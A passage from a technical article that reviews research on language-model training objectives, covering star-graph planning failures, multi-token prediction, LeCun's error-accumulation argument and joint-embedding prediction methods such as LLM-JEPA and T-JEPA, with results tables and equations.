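| Small GPT, earlier steps hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With standard training, both models do about as well as guessing, and worse on the graphs with 20 arms. Mamba, a recurrent network that does not use attention, gives similar results, so the failure is not specific to Transformers. To check that the models had learned the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. Except on graphs with 20 arms, where training went badly, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

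This is a different problem from the better-known complaint that small errors pile up as an autoregressive model writes. When the small GPT was given the correct first node, it wrote the rest of the path almost perfectly, even on arms of 40 nodes, so it fails at the first step. A program that checks the output and backtracks can rescue a model that has a good plan and occasionally slips, but this model is only guessing which arm to take. A program could still try every arm of the star in turn, but then the program would be doing the planning.

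### What the failure depends on

The models that wrote the path backwards were also trained on next-token prediction, and they solved nearly every problem, so the star graph does not show that next-token prediction prevents planning. Models fail on it when the answer has to begin with the hardest decision and they cannot work that decision out first. A chain of thought that traced the path back from the goal would let them do this, so models that reason at length before answering are much less exposed to the problem than the models in the experiment. Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves suggest training on intermediate steps, though they doubt that anyone could supply them for a task like writing a story.

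In the rows marked "earlier steps hidden", the researchers replaced the correct steps in the input with a repeated dummy token, so the network had to predict the entire path from the graph alone, in both training and testing. A masked diffusion model has nearly the same task when its whole answer is masked, although its attention is usually bidirectional. Without the lookup, GPT-2 Large learned to predict the last nodes of the path first and the first node last, which is consistent with working backwards from the goal.

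However, this remedy is fragile. GPT-2 Large failed completely on graphs with 20-node arms and on graphs with 20 arms. The small GPT solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most of these cases, the models could not fit even the training examples.

In another experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node of the path, with the later nodes removed. It still did no better than chance, which helps explain why the later nodes matter. The model needs them as a training signal, in a form that it cannot get by lookup, so they are not simply a distraction from the first node.

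Evidence outside graph tasks is thin. On three-digit addition, a small GPT learned from fewer examples when it could not see the earlier digits of the answer, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture that models trained on novels will write arbitrary plot twists. An author has to plan the explanation of a twist before writing it, but a model in training can read the twist first and infer the explanation from it. They don't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

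### How multi-token prediction works

Multi-token prediction is a milder way of hiding the next step. All the heads predict from the same internal state, which the trunk computes from the correct text so far, and each head's loss helps train the trunk.

In the example graph, after the start node 5, the second head has to predict 1 without receiving 9, the node in between, as input, so it cannot look up the edge from 9. It has to find which arm leads to 6. If the trunk learns to do this, the first head can use the result.

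The model normally generates text using only the first head, one token at a time. The other heads can also draft several tokens for the first head to check. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) used this method to make a model that predicts four tokens generate text about three times as fast.

Multi-token prediction therefore keeps next-token prediction, both as one term of the loss and as the way the model generates text. Experiments with it test the effect of adding an objective, not of removing next-token prediction. They still help explain the star-graph failure. If a model succeeds once it has a second head, with the next-token loss still in place, then that loss was insufficient rather than actively harmful.

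DeepSeek-V3, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses a different design. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, describe it as a sequence of modules instead of parallel heads:

$$h_i^{(n)} = F_n\big(\big[\,h_i^{(n-1)};\; e(x_{i+n-1})\,\big]\big).$$

To predict the token $n$ places ahead, module $F_n$ takes the previous module's state and the embedding $e$ of the actual token just before the one it predicts. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. This input helps avoid combinations such as "New Angeles", because the module that predicts the second word receives the first. On a star graph, however, it should bring the shortcut back, because the second module receives the 9 and only has to look up where 9 leads.

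Many comparisons between multi-token and next-token models also put the multi-token model at a disadvantage by giving it fewer layers to predict the next token. In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, each extra head is a full Transformer layer, so they remove one layer from the trunk for each head they add, which keeps the number of parameters equal. A four-token model that generates text with only its first head therefore passes each token through three fewer layers than the next-token model. This makes its gains more impressive, but its losses are harder to interpret because the missing layers may cause some of them.

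### Gains in programming, mixed results in mathematics

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on code. The small multi-token models did worse than next-token models of the same size, but the large ones did better. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP.

The gains also depend on the test and the amount of training. These are the percentages of problems that models with 7 billion parameters solved at the first attempt, with only the introductory problems counted for APPS.

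| Training | Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 billion tokens | 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 | 40.7 | 31.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 4.3 |

After a trillion tokens, or four passes over the same code, the four-token model's advantage was smaller on MBPP and gone on HumanEval. On APPS, it was behind next-token prediction at both points in training. A model that predicted six tokens did better than next-token prediction on APPS, so the best number of tokens to predict seems to vary with the task.

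The benefit does not depend on keeping the extra heads. Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned their models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems and their hardest programming test. The best method overall was to pretrain with four heads, discard three, and fine-tune on next-token prediction alone, so multi-token pretraining had evidently improved the trunk.

The pattern is different in mathematics. Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on ordinary text and tested them on GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt so that the models would write out their steps. The two-token model was clearly better than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens, but worse after 500 billion. The four-token model was worse both times. The gain appeared only with the smaller amount of training, and current models train on trillions of tokens, but later papers sometimes cite this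 work as evidence of gains in mathematics.

Zuhri and colleagues found no clear benefit in mathematics either. They pretrained models on 104 billion tokens of educational web text and then continued training on mathematics:

| | GSM8K, 1.8B | MATH, 1.8B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 39.2 | 13.3 | 53.5 | 21.7 |
| Multi-token, parallel heads | 38.6 | 15.0 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
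| Multi-token, DeepSeek's design | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Token order | 45.6 | 16.7 | 55.6 | 20.4 |

The scores for DeepSeek's design are so low that something probably went wrong in the continued training. The same 7-billion-parameter model was only slightly behind the others on most general tests, and DeepSeek-V3 itself is good at mathematics.

The last row is Zuhri and colleagues' own method. They think predicting the exact token several places ahead is too hard to be useful, and point out that in a small model with 16 heads the loss rises steadily with distance. Instead, they train the model to rank the vocabulary by how soon each token will appear. If "cat sat on" comes next, the model should rank "cat" first, then "sat", then "on", then words that do not appear soon. A token that next occurs $d$ places ahead, within a window of $W$ places, has a target score of $W - d$. The model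 learns this ranking alongside next-token prediction.

Token order prediction has the highest GSM8K score at both sizes, but next-token prediction is ahead on MATH at 7 billion parameters. Token order prediction adds only one output layer, so its trunk keeps its full depth, while the multi-token trunks lost three layers. This difference in depth may explain some of its lead over multi-token prediction.

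### Path-finding, Countdown and satisfiability

The results are much stronger when researchers train small models on a single puzzle. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to the star graph with two arms of five nodes. A model with 16 million parameters that predicted two tokens ahead found every path after training on half a million examples. The next-token model stayed at 50% accuracy however much data it had. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time with the ordinary next-token head, so the difference came from training.

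Zuhri and colleagues report star graphs on which both kinds of multi-token prediction failed and only the token-order method found the path. But Huang and colleagues also got good results on a larger star, with five arms of five nodes, using a standard eight-layer Transformer. The next-token model learned 97% of the training examples but scored 20% on new ones, the same as guessing an arm at random. The model that predicted three tokens scored 100% on both.

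Huang and colleagues designed a second task, finding a path in a binary tree, to test whether multi-token prediction does more than block the shortcut. The path branches at every node, so a model can no longer find the next step just by looking up the edge that leaves the last node. Next-token models began to learn this task and improved with more data, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. Multi-token models were still ahead in most settings, especially with little data or small networks. Huang and colleagues warn that a large next-token model with plenty of data may memorise all the possible graphs, so the comparison is less informative in that setting.

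They then tried two harder puzzles, Countdown and 3-SAT. For Countdown, they trained a model with 85 million parameters on a million problems. In 3-SAT, the solver has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For this puzzle, they trained a model with 5.3 million parameters on 50,000 problems, each with 7 variables and 45 conditions.

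| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large. Seven variables allow 128 combinations of values, and each condition rules out an eighth of them, so a typical problem with 45 conditions has very few solutions. The first value has to fit one of those solutions. The last value is much easier to predict, because during training the model is given the six correct values before it and only has to pick the value that satisfies the remaining conditions. The star graph also has a hard prediction at the start and easy ones at the end, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether this kind of shortcut explains the result on 3-SAT.

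On Countdown, predicting seven tokens improves the score by less than five points, and predicting two improves it by almost nothing. Huang and colleagues also report each model's best score during training rather than its final one, which makes the scores more subject to luck. Of the two tasks, Countdown is closer to ordinary arithmetic reasoning, so its small gain fits the weak results on GSM8K better than the 3-SAT result does.

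Multi-token prediction hurt small models trained on code, yet here it helps even smaller models. One likely reason is that the question almost entirely determines the correct path or assignment, so a second head has something definite to learn. In ordinary text, much of what comes several words later is impossible to predict.

### How a two-layer model learns to work backwards

Huang and colleagues also analysed mathematically how a very small model could learn this. They used a star with two arms of three nodes and a simplified Transformer with two attention layers. Suppose the edges are 5→2, 9→6, 2→8 and 5→9, the goal is 6 and the start is 5. The input then has ten tokens:

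| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The model has to write 9. It can do so in two steps:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it. Position 10 therefore picks up the goal, 6, from position 9. Position 4 picks up the 9 from position 3.
2. In the second layer, position 10 searches for the token it has picked up. It finds 6 at position 4, in the edge 9→6, and reads what the first layer stored there, which is 9. (The goal at position 9 also matches, but the model learns to ignore that position.)

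So the model starts from the goal and follows an edge backwards. Both training methods could in principle produce this solution. To see why they differ, let $w(k)$ be the weight that the first layer gives to the token $k$ places back. The solution needs a large $w(1)$.

In the simplified model, the second head reads directly from the first layer. It predicts the token two steps ahead, which on such a short path is the goal. The goal always comes immediately before the last position, so training on this head's loss raises $w(1)$ from the start. Once the first layer copies the preceding token, the second layer only has to learn to match identical nodes.

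With next-token prediction alone, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second layer. At the beginning the second layer has learned nothing and averages over all positions. The target, 9, may be anywhere in the edge list but is never in position 9, where the goal stands. Attending one place back from the last position therefore looks like a mistake. Averaged over random graphs, the gradient of the next-token loss is

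$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}}{\partial w(1)} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{648} > 0.$$

The first term comes from position 10 and the second from position 9. Because the gradient is positive, training lowers $w(1)$, while it raises the weights for tokens further back.

The proof covers less than the experiments do. The next-token calculation applies only to the first moment of training, so it shows that the model starts learning in the wrong direction but doesn't rule out a later correction. For the multi-token model, the proof assumes that the first layer is trained and frozen before the second is trained, whereas a real network trains all its layers at once. The proof also uses an unusually convenient target for the second head, the goal itself. On a path of five nodes, the token two steps after the start is a node in the middle, yet two-token prediction worked in experiments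 on those paths too.

The solution in the proof is also incomplete. After the two-layer model makes the hard choice correctly by writing 9, it fails at the easy next step. Its first layer still picks up the goal from the same position, and its second layer returns 9 again instead of 6. Larger trained networks do not have this problem. In the eight-layer model, attention during the first choice went mostly to the goal under multi-token training and to the start node under next-token training, which is consistent with the multi-token model working backwards.

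### Connections that the training data never show

A planner also has to combine routes it has learned separately. If the training data contain paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, a model should still be able to find a path from A to C. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which next-token models scored over 90% when the training data contained a path between the two nodes, or between the target and a neighbour of the start. When the connection was one step more remote, accuracy fell to about 60%.

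They analyse a one-layer model that scores each possible next node $k$, given the current node $i$ and the target $j$, by adding two numbers:

$$\text{score}(k) = M_{ik} + V_{jk}.$$

$M_{ik}$ is high if the model has learned an edge from $i$ to $k$, and $V_{jk}$ is high if it has learned that $k$ leads to $j$. Next-token training raises $V_{jk}$ only for nodes $k$ that appeared on some training path to $j$.

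Two-token prediction adds a table of which node follows which and uses it to predict the node after next. If a training path to $j$ has node $m$ two steps ahead, training makes $m$ more likely by raising the scores of the nodes that lead to $m$ in this table. These include nodes that never appeared on a training path to $j$, so the model can learn that they lead to $j$ too.

Because both numbers receive the same correction, the update also raises $M_{ik}$, and the model may learn an edge from $i$ to $k$ that does not exist. In experiments on artificial graphs and on Blocksworld, a planning test about stacking blocks, Zhong and colleagues judged this risk limited and outweighed by the model's better knowledge of which nodes can reach which.

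A second paper by much of the same team, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), examines the false edges more closely. They trained a small linear model on just two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. With next-token prediction, the model learned only the edges in the data. With two-token prediction, it also strengthened A→D, which is in neither path. E comes two steps after A, and D leads to E, so learning to predict E from A partly reinforced D as the step between them.

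In larger models, they looked at pairs of situations in which the next token differs but the token after it is the same. On random graphs, the average similarity between the network's internal states for such pairs was 0.05 with next-token training and 0.23 with two-token training, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. Representing situations with a common future similarly is useful when only the destination matters, but it can obscure which moves the rules allow. Next-token models also have trouble with this. Zhong and colleagues describe an earlier study of Manhattan taxi routes in which such models predicted the next turn almost perfectly but had no coherent map of the streets.

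Their remedy adds a loss on the internal states themselves. When the network predicts $k$ tokens ahead from position $n$, it has to match the state $h_{n+k-1}$ that it will compute once it has read the tokens in between:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \sum_{k=2}^{K} \big\| \hat h_{n,k} - h_{n+k-1} \big\|^2.$$

A similar term pulls the predicted state towards the embedding of the correct token. Zhong and colleagues report that the model then took fewer illegal shortcuts and handled disruptions better, both on artificial graphs and on the taxi routes. The loss on internal states is a form of joint-embedding prediction, added here to a model that still predicts tokens.

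## The view that models should predict representations instead of words

Zhong and colleagues' loss on internal states supplements token prediction. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had proposed a more radical change in his position paper *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022). He wants machines to learn mainly by predicting representations and to reason by searching over them.

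LeCun's argument starts with perception. A model that predicts the next frame of a street scene has to account for every leaf on every tree, although a driver only needs to know whether the car ahead will turn. An encoder that first reduces the scene to a representation can leave out the leaves, so the model no longer spends capacity on them. Text also contains irrelevant detail. "She runs 72 kilometres in total" and "altogether the distance is 72 km" share hardly any tokens but give the same answer, and the next-token loss penalises a model for failing to predict which wording comes next.

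Reasoning, in this design, is a search for a good sequence of actions. A world model $g$ predicts the abstract state $s_t$ that follows from the previous state and an action $a_t$, and a cost function $C$ rates each state. The system looks for the actions that minimise the total cost:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = g(s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

All the parts are differentiable, so the system can improve a plan by following gradients as well as by trying alternatives. The position paper's abstract also calls for representations at several levels of abstraction. For example, a traveller first decides to fly and only later works out how to get to the airport.

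The argument about wasted capacity is weaker for text than for video. A next-token model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it does not have to commit to one wording. Its internal states also contain information about more than the next word. Wyatt and colleagues describe a study of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in which simple readouts from the middle layers predicted two or three tokens ahead. They conclude that such models may be limited by having to express ideas one token at a time, rather than by an inability to represent them.

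LeCun's later statements are blunter. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that autoregressive models are useful but lack essential components for human-level intelligence, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. In September 2025 he told a New York University seminar that autoregressive models "are doomed" and presented joint-embedding prediction as the alternative, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

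### Do errors accumulate?

The best-known reason he gives for this verdict concerns how the models write, not how they learn. In a series of posts on Twitter, LeCun let $e$ be the probability that any one token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
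| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun wrote that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He concluded that language models would have to stop being autoregressive without losing their fluency. But the formula applies to any model that commits to tokens it can't take back, including masked diffusion models, which don't have to write left to right.

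The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same everywhere. LeCun himself called independent errors a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it gets about 50% of its 1,000-token answers right, not the 0.004% that a uniform 1% rate would give. The risk within an answer also depends more on the number of difficult decisions than on the number of tokens, so spelling out an easy intermediate step can make an answer more likely to be correct even though it adds tokens.

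The formula also leaves no room for recovery. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong result, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. A small change to the model shows how much this matters. If a model goes wrong with probability $e$ at each token, and returns to a correct line of reasoning with probability $r$ at each token after that, the chance that it is on track after $n$ tokens is

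$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, this levels off at 91%, however long the text gets. A model has to learn how to recover from mistakes, and finished texts seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction. Reinforcement learning can give it practice, because the model then learns from its own attempts.

Some wrong tokens also matter more than others. One wrong character can ruin a program, but an error in a chain of thought does no harm if the model corrects it before the final answer. LeCun's definition allows for different wordings, since the tree of correct answers has many branches, but it assumes that a model can't return to the tree after a false start.

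By 2026, autoregressive reasoning models often write ten thousand tokens or more on a hard problem. Under LeCun's formula, such a model could answer correctly 90% of the time only if it made at most about one error per 95,000 tokens. Real chains of thought contain false starts and corrections far more often than that. Models still fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, so errors do accumulate, but much more slowly than a fixed rate of unrecoverable errors implies. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats whether it describes systems that can check their work as an empirical question. He argues that LeCun's formula is the wrong description of these systems if a model of recoverable errors fits them better.

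Searching over abstract states would not automatically avoid the problem either, because a world model that predicts many steps ahead also builds on its own predictions. If one abstract step replaced 50 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would need only 20 steps, and with a 1% error rate per step, 82% of answers would have no errors. But if each step still involved 50 decisions, each with a 1% error rate, the error rate per step would be about 39%, and the gain would disappear.

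### How joint-embedding prediction avoids collapse

Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, explain that models that predict representations usually have three networks. A context encoder turns the visible part of the data into a representation, a target encoder does the same for the hidden part, and a predictor tries to predict the second representation from the first. In I-JEPA, the version for images, the hidden parts are blocks of the image.

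To discourage collapse, in which both encoders output the same list of numbers for everything, most systems do not let the loss change the target encoder directly. Instead, the target encoder's parameters $\bar\theta$ slowly follow those of the context encoder:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

With $\tau = 0.996$, a common choice, each training step moves the target encoder 0.4% of the way towards the context encoder. The context encoder can't make its task easier by pulling the target towards its own prediction, so it has to learn something about the data. This makes collapse less likely, but still possible, because a constant representation would give a loss of zero.

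Predicting representations works well for images. In a small comparison by Dutta and colleagues, I-JEPA scored 0.79 on a measure of robustness to hidden parts of the picture, while a model that reconstructs pixels scored 0.55. A third method, which trains a model to give two altered copies of a picture matching representations, scored 0.75.

### LLM-JEPA

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025) brought the idea to language models in *LLM-JEPA*. They use pairs of texts that express the same thing in different forms, such as a description and the code for it. Their loss adds joint-embedding prediction to next-token prediction:

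$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{description})),\; \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big).$$

The language model is the encoder. Its internal state at the last token of a text is the representation of that text, and an attention mask prevents the description and the code from attending to each other. The same network is also the predictor, with up to four special tokens appended to the description to give it some extra computation. The distance $d$ depends on the angle between the two representations.

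They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small autoregressive model from Meta, with and without the added term. In NL-RX, which has two versions, SYNTH and TURK, the model has to write a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that matches a description. In Spider, it has to turn a question into a database query. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Test | Next-token loss | With joint-embedding loss |
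|---|---|---|
| NL-RX-SYNTH | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| NL-RX-TURK | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| Spider | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| GSM8K | 32.4% | 36.4% |

The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison somewhat favours the new method. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero chose the best learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning, then tried up to 20 settings of the added term and reported the best result. The gains also shrink when the model is already good at the task. For example, OLMo 2 1B improved only from 87.1% to 87.5% on NL-RX-SYNTH.

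Two models built for reasoning improved slightly on GSM8K. Qwen3 1.7B rose from 44.3% to 45.0%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 13.9% to 15.0%. These scores are so low for reasoning models that the fine-tuning or the scoring must have suppressed much of their ability, so they are a poor test of whether the added loss helps reasoning.

During fine-tuning on NL-RX-SYNTH, the next-token loss followed almost the same curve with and without the added term, yet the final accuracy was 71% with the term and 52% without it. This bears on the argument that the objective does not matter, because it shows that two models with nearly the same next-token loss can have very different abilities.

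To find out how much each part contributes, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero varied the weights of the two losses:

| Weight of next-token loss | Weight of joint-embedding loss | Accuracy on NL-RX-SYNTH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57.3% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 70.4% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |

Without the next-token loss, the model produced only empty outputs, even though it had started as a working language model. The researchers conclude that joint-embedding prediction mainly acts as a regulariser, an extra constraint that keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Nothing in the run without next-token loss trained the model to turn its representations into text, so the zero in the last row doesn't show that they were useless for reasoning. But the successful runs all include next-token prediction, so they can't show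 what joint-embedding prediction achieves without it.

Almost all of these experiments also start with a model already trained by next-token prediction. One exception used a network with random initial weights and trained it on a collection of paraphrases, where it had to predict the representation of one version of a sentence from another. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 56.6% without the added loss and about 50% for guessing.

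### What the added loss improves

*ER-JEPA*, a follow-up, helps explain the gains on regular expressions. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) sorted the errors that Llama 3.2 1B made on NL-RX-SYNTH after ordinary fine-tuning. In about 81% of them, the model had written too many tokens. LLM-JEPA got 53% of these cases right, but only 21% of those where the expression had the right length and the wrong content, so a large part of the improvement came from learning when to stop.

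Pu and colleagues also found that LLM-JEPA kept making mistakes after its predicted representations matched the targets almost perfectly. Evidently, a representation can be close to the right one and still lead to a wrong expression. To address this, they stored earlier training pairs and mixed them into later steps, applying both losses to them again. At equal training compute, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 83.7%, although the representations matched slightly less well.

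Most of that improvement did not depend on the memory. Accuracy was already about 81% when the researchers applied the extra losses to the current examples instead of stored ones. Giving LLM-JEPA the same number of tokens did not help. Its accuracy averaged 62% and varied widely between runs. The results are therefore better evidence about how to fine-tune a small model on a few thousand examples than about whether models should predict representations instead of words.

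They also provide a small test of error accumulation, on a task where a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The table compares regular expressions of at most 10 tokens with the 68 test cases of more than 20 tokens.

| Training | Up to 10 tokens | More than 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 83.6% | 33.5% |
| LLM-JEPA | 85.2% | 56.8% |
| ER-JEPA | 89.8% | 78.5% |

Accuracy falls with length in every row, as LeCun's argument implies. But the size of the drop ranges from 50 points to 11, and better training removed most of it even though all three models write from left to right.

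### Joint-embedding prediction for masked diffusion

LLM-JEPA needs paired texts and about twice the training compute of ordinary fine-tuning. *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) avoids the need for pairs by using a masked diffusion model. Nam masks 20% of the tokens in one copy of each text and 70% in a second copy. The model learns to predict the second copy's representation from the first's, while the diffusion loss trains it to restore the tokens masked in the first. This uses a third more compute than ordinary diffusion training.

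The model predicts the copy with less content from the copy with more. It already sees most of what the target contains, so the task requires less inference than in I-JEPA, where the model has to infer the missing part of a picture.

In the paper's main comparison, the largest gain is on GSM8K, where LLaDA improved from 42.6% to 61.3% in a single run. Over three runs with the same settings, the average rose from 55.1% to 58.1%, and accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning varied by about 9 points between runs. With a much lower learning rate, the results were steadier, and the added loss raised average accuracy from 65.2% to 67.1%, improving it in all three runs. Nie and colleagues reported 70.3% for the LLaDA base model before any fine-tuning, although they used a different test procedure.

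On Django, a test of writing Python code from descriptions, the share of exact matches rose by 22 points in a single run. By Nam's breakdown, 18.5 of those points came from answers where LLaDA no longer added extra text after correct code. Much of LLM-JEPA's apparent gain also came from stopping at the right point. A more lenient measure that ignores extra text after the code improved by only 0.2 points over three runs.

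### Why text may resist the objective

All these systems still use a loss on tokens. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, ask why joint-embedding prediction alone has not become a standard way to train text encoders, even though it works for images, video and audio.

Their answer is that a gap in a text usually has several good fillings. After "she poured herself a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee". A predictor that outputs a single representation $\hat z$ and minimises the squared distance to the target $z$ does best by predicting the average of the possible targets:

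$$\hat z = \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{context}] = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{context})\, h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the representation that filling $s$ would produce. The average of "tea" and "coffee" may not correspond to any drink. A next-token model faces the same uncertainty, but it can express it by giving each word half of the probability.

This also creates pressure towards collapse. The expected loss has two parts:

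$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{context}]\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid \text{context})\big].$$

A better predictor can reduce only the first part, but the encoder can reduce the second by giving different fillings similar representations. Suppose it represents "tea" as 1 and "coffee" as −1, and both are equally likely. The best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1. If the encoder moves the two words to 0.1 and −0.1, the error drops to 0.01, but the representation loses most of the difference between them. Dinh and Vo argue that the pressure to shrink such differences is weaker for images because the surrounding picture largely determines a hidden patch.

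To test the explanation, they trained an image model on 100,000 pictures and a text model, T-JEPA, on 100,000 sentences, with no loss on tokens. For the text model, the context carried little information about the target from early in training. At step 9,340, the model's loss on unseen sentences rose sharply. The effective rank of its representations, a measure of how many directions they spread over, later fell from 4.7 to 1.6. The image model stayed stable. Five repetitions of the text experiment on different samples of sentences showed the same pattern.

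Poor predictability came before collapse, which fits the explanation. The evidence for the role of ambiguity is less clear. The measured spread of possible targets was similar for images and text until about step 7,000, when a gap opened. The training settings may also have contributed, because the learning rate was still rising towards a peak of five times its starting value when the text model became unstable. Even the successful image model had an effective rank of only about 4.8 in a space of 1,280 dimensions.

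In a second experiment, Dinh and Vo trained several encoders on 3 million sentences and froze them before testing. The tests included IMDB, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Encoder | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, predicting hidden tokens | 81.9% | 59.7% |
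| BYOL, some words replaced | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| BYOL, some words hidden | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| T-JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

BYOL also learns by matching representations, but of two versions of the same sentence. It failed when both versions had gaps, and did moderately well when one version was complete and the other had some words replaced by plausible alternatives. This supports the idea that ambiguous gaps cause the problem. The comparison leaves out data2vec, a 2022 method that also predicts representations from masked input and that its developers tested on text. Dinh and Vo cite it as an important precursor, so it would have been an obvious method to compare with T-JEPA.

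The objection applies to predictors that give a single answer. LeCun's original design gives the predictor an additional variable so that one context can lead to several predictions, but T-JEPA omits this variable. Dinh and Vo themselves suggest predicting distributions or larger units of meaning. The objection is also weaker for many reasoning steps than for ordinary prose, because the context often determines the result. For example, only 48 correctly completes "12 × 4 =". The pairs in LLM-JEPA are similar, since a description of a search pattern leaves few ways to write the code.

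None of these text models shows multi-step reasoning learned from joint-embedding prediction alone. LLM-JEPA, ER-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA depend on a loss on tokens, and T-JEPA fails at tasks far simpler than GSM8K. Dinh and Vo report no counterexample in their review of related work, though it is not exhaustive. LeCun's claim about reasoning has been tested even less than his claim about learning, because none of the four systems searches over abstract states. The three that can write answers do so token by token, with the usual decoding methods.

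## The view that left-to-right is the better order for reasoning

A worked solution usually starts with what is given, derives intermediate results and ends with the answer. In that order, each step is fairly easy to predict because it follows from earlier ones. Predicting the steps in another order can mean guessing a premise from its consequences, or an answer before the calculation behind it. On this view, next-token prediction suits reasoning because its fixed order matches the order in which people write arguments, while much of the training in masked diffusion goes to harder predictions that the model may never need to make.

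### A text that is easy in one order and hard in another

Kim and colleagues formalized the argument about training. The random string followed by its hash is an extreme case, so they looked for harmless-looking texts with the same property. In their model, a text contains hidden variables, which are drawn at random, and observations, which follow from the hidden variables by simple rules.

Suppose a text first lists the colours of $N$ dots, each chosen at random from five, and then states for every pair of dots whether their colours differ. Prediction is easy in this order. Nobody can guess a random colour correctly more than one time in five, so there is nothing to learn about the first part, and each statement in the second part follows from two colours already listed.

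Now hide all the colours and most of the statements, and ask the model to restore the colours. It has to find a colouring that fits the statements it can see. The difficulty depends on how many visible statements of the form "these two differ" involve each dot, on average:

- Below about 13.2, the statements contain too little information for any method to beat guessing.
- Above 16, efficient algorithms can recover much of the colouring, apart from which colour is called red and which blue.
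- In between, the information is there, but nobody knows an efficient way to extract it.

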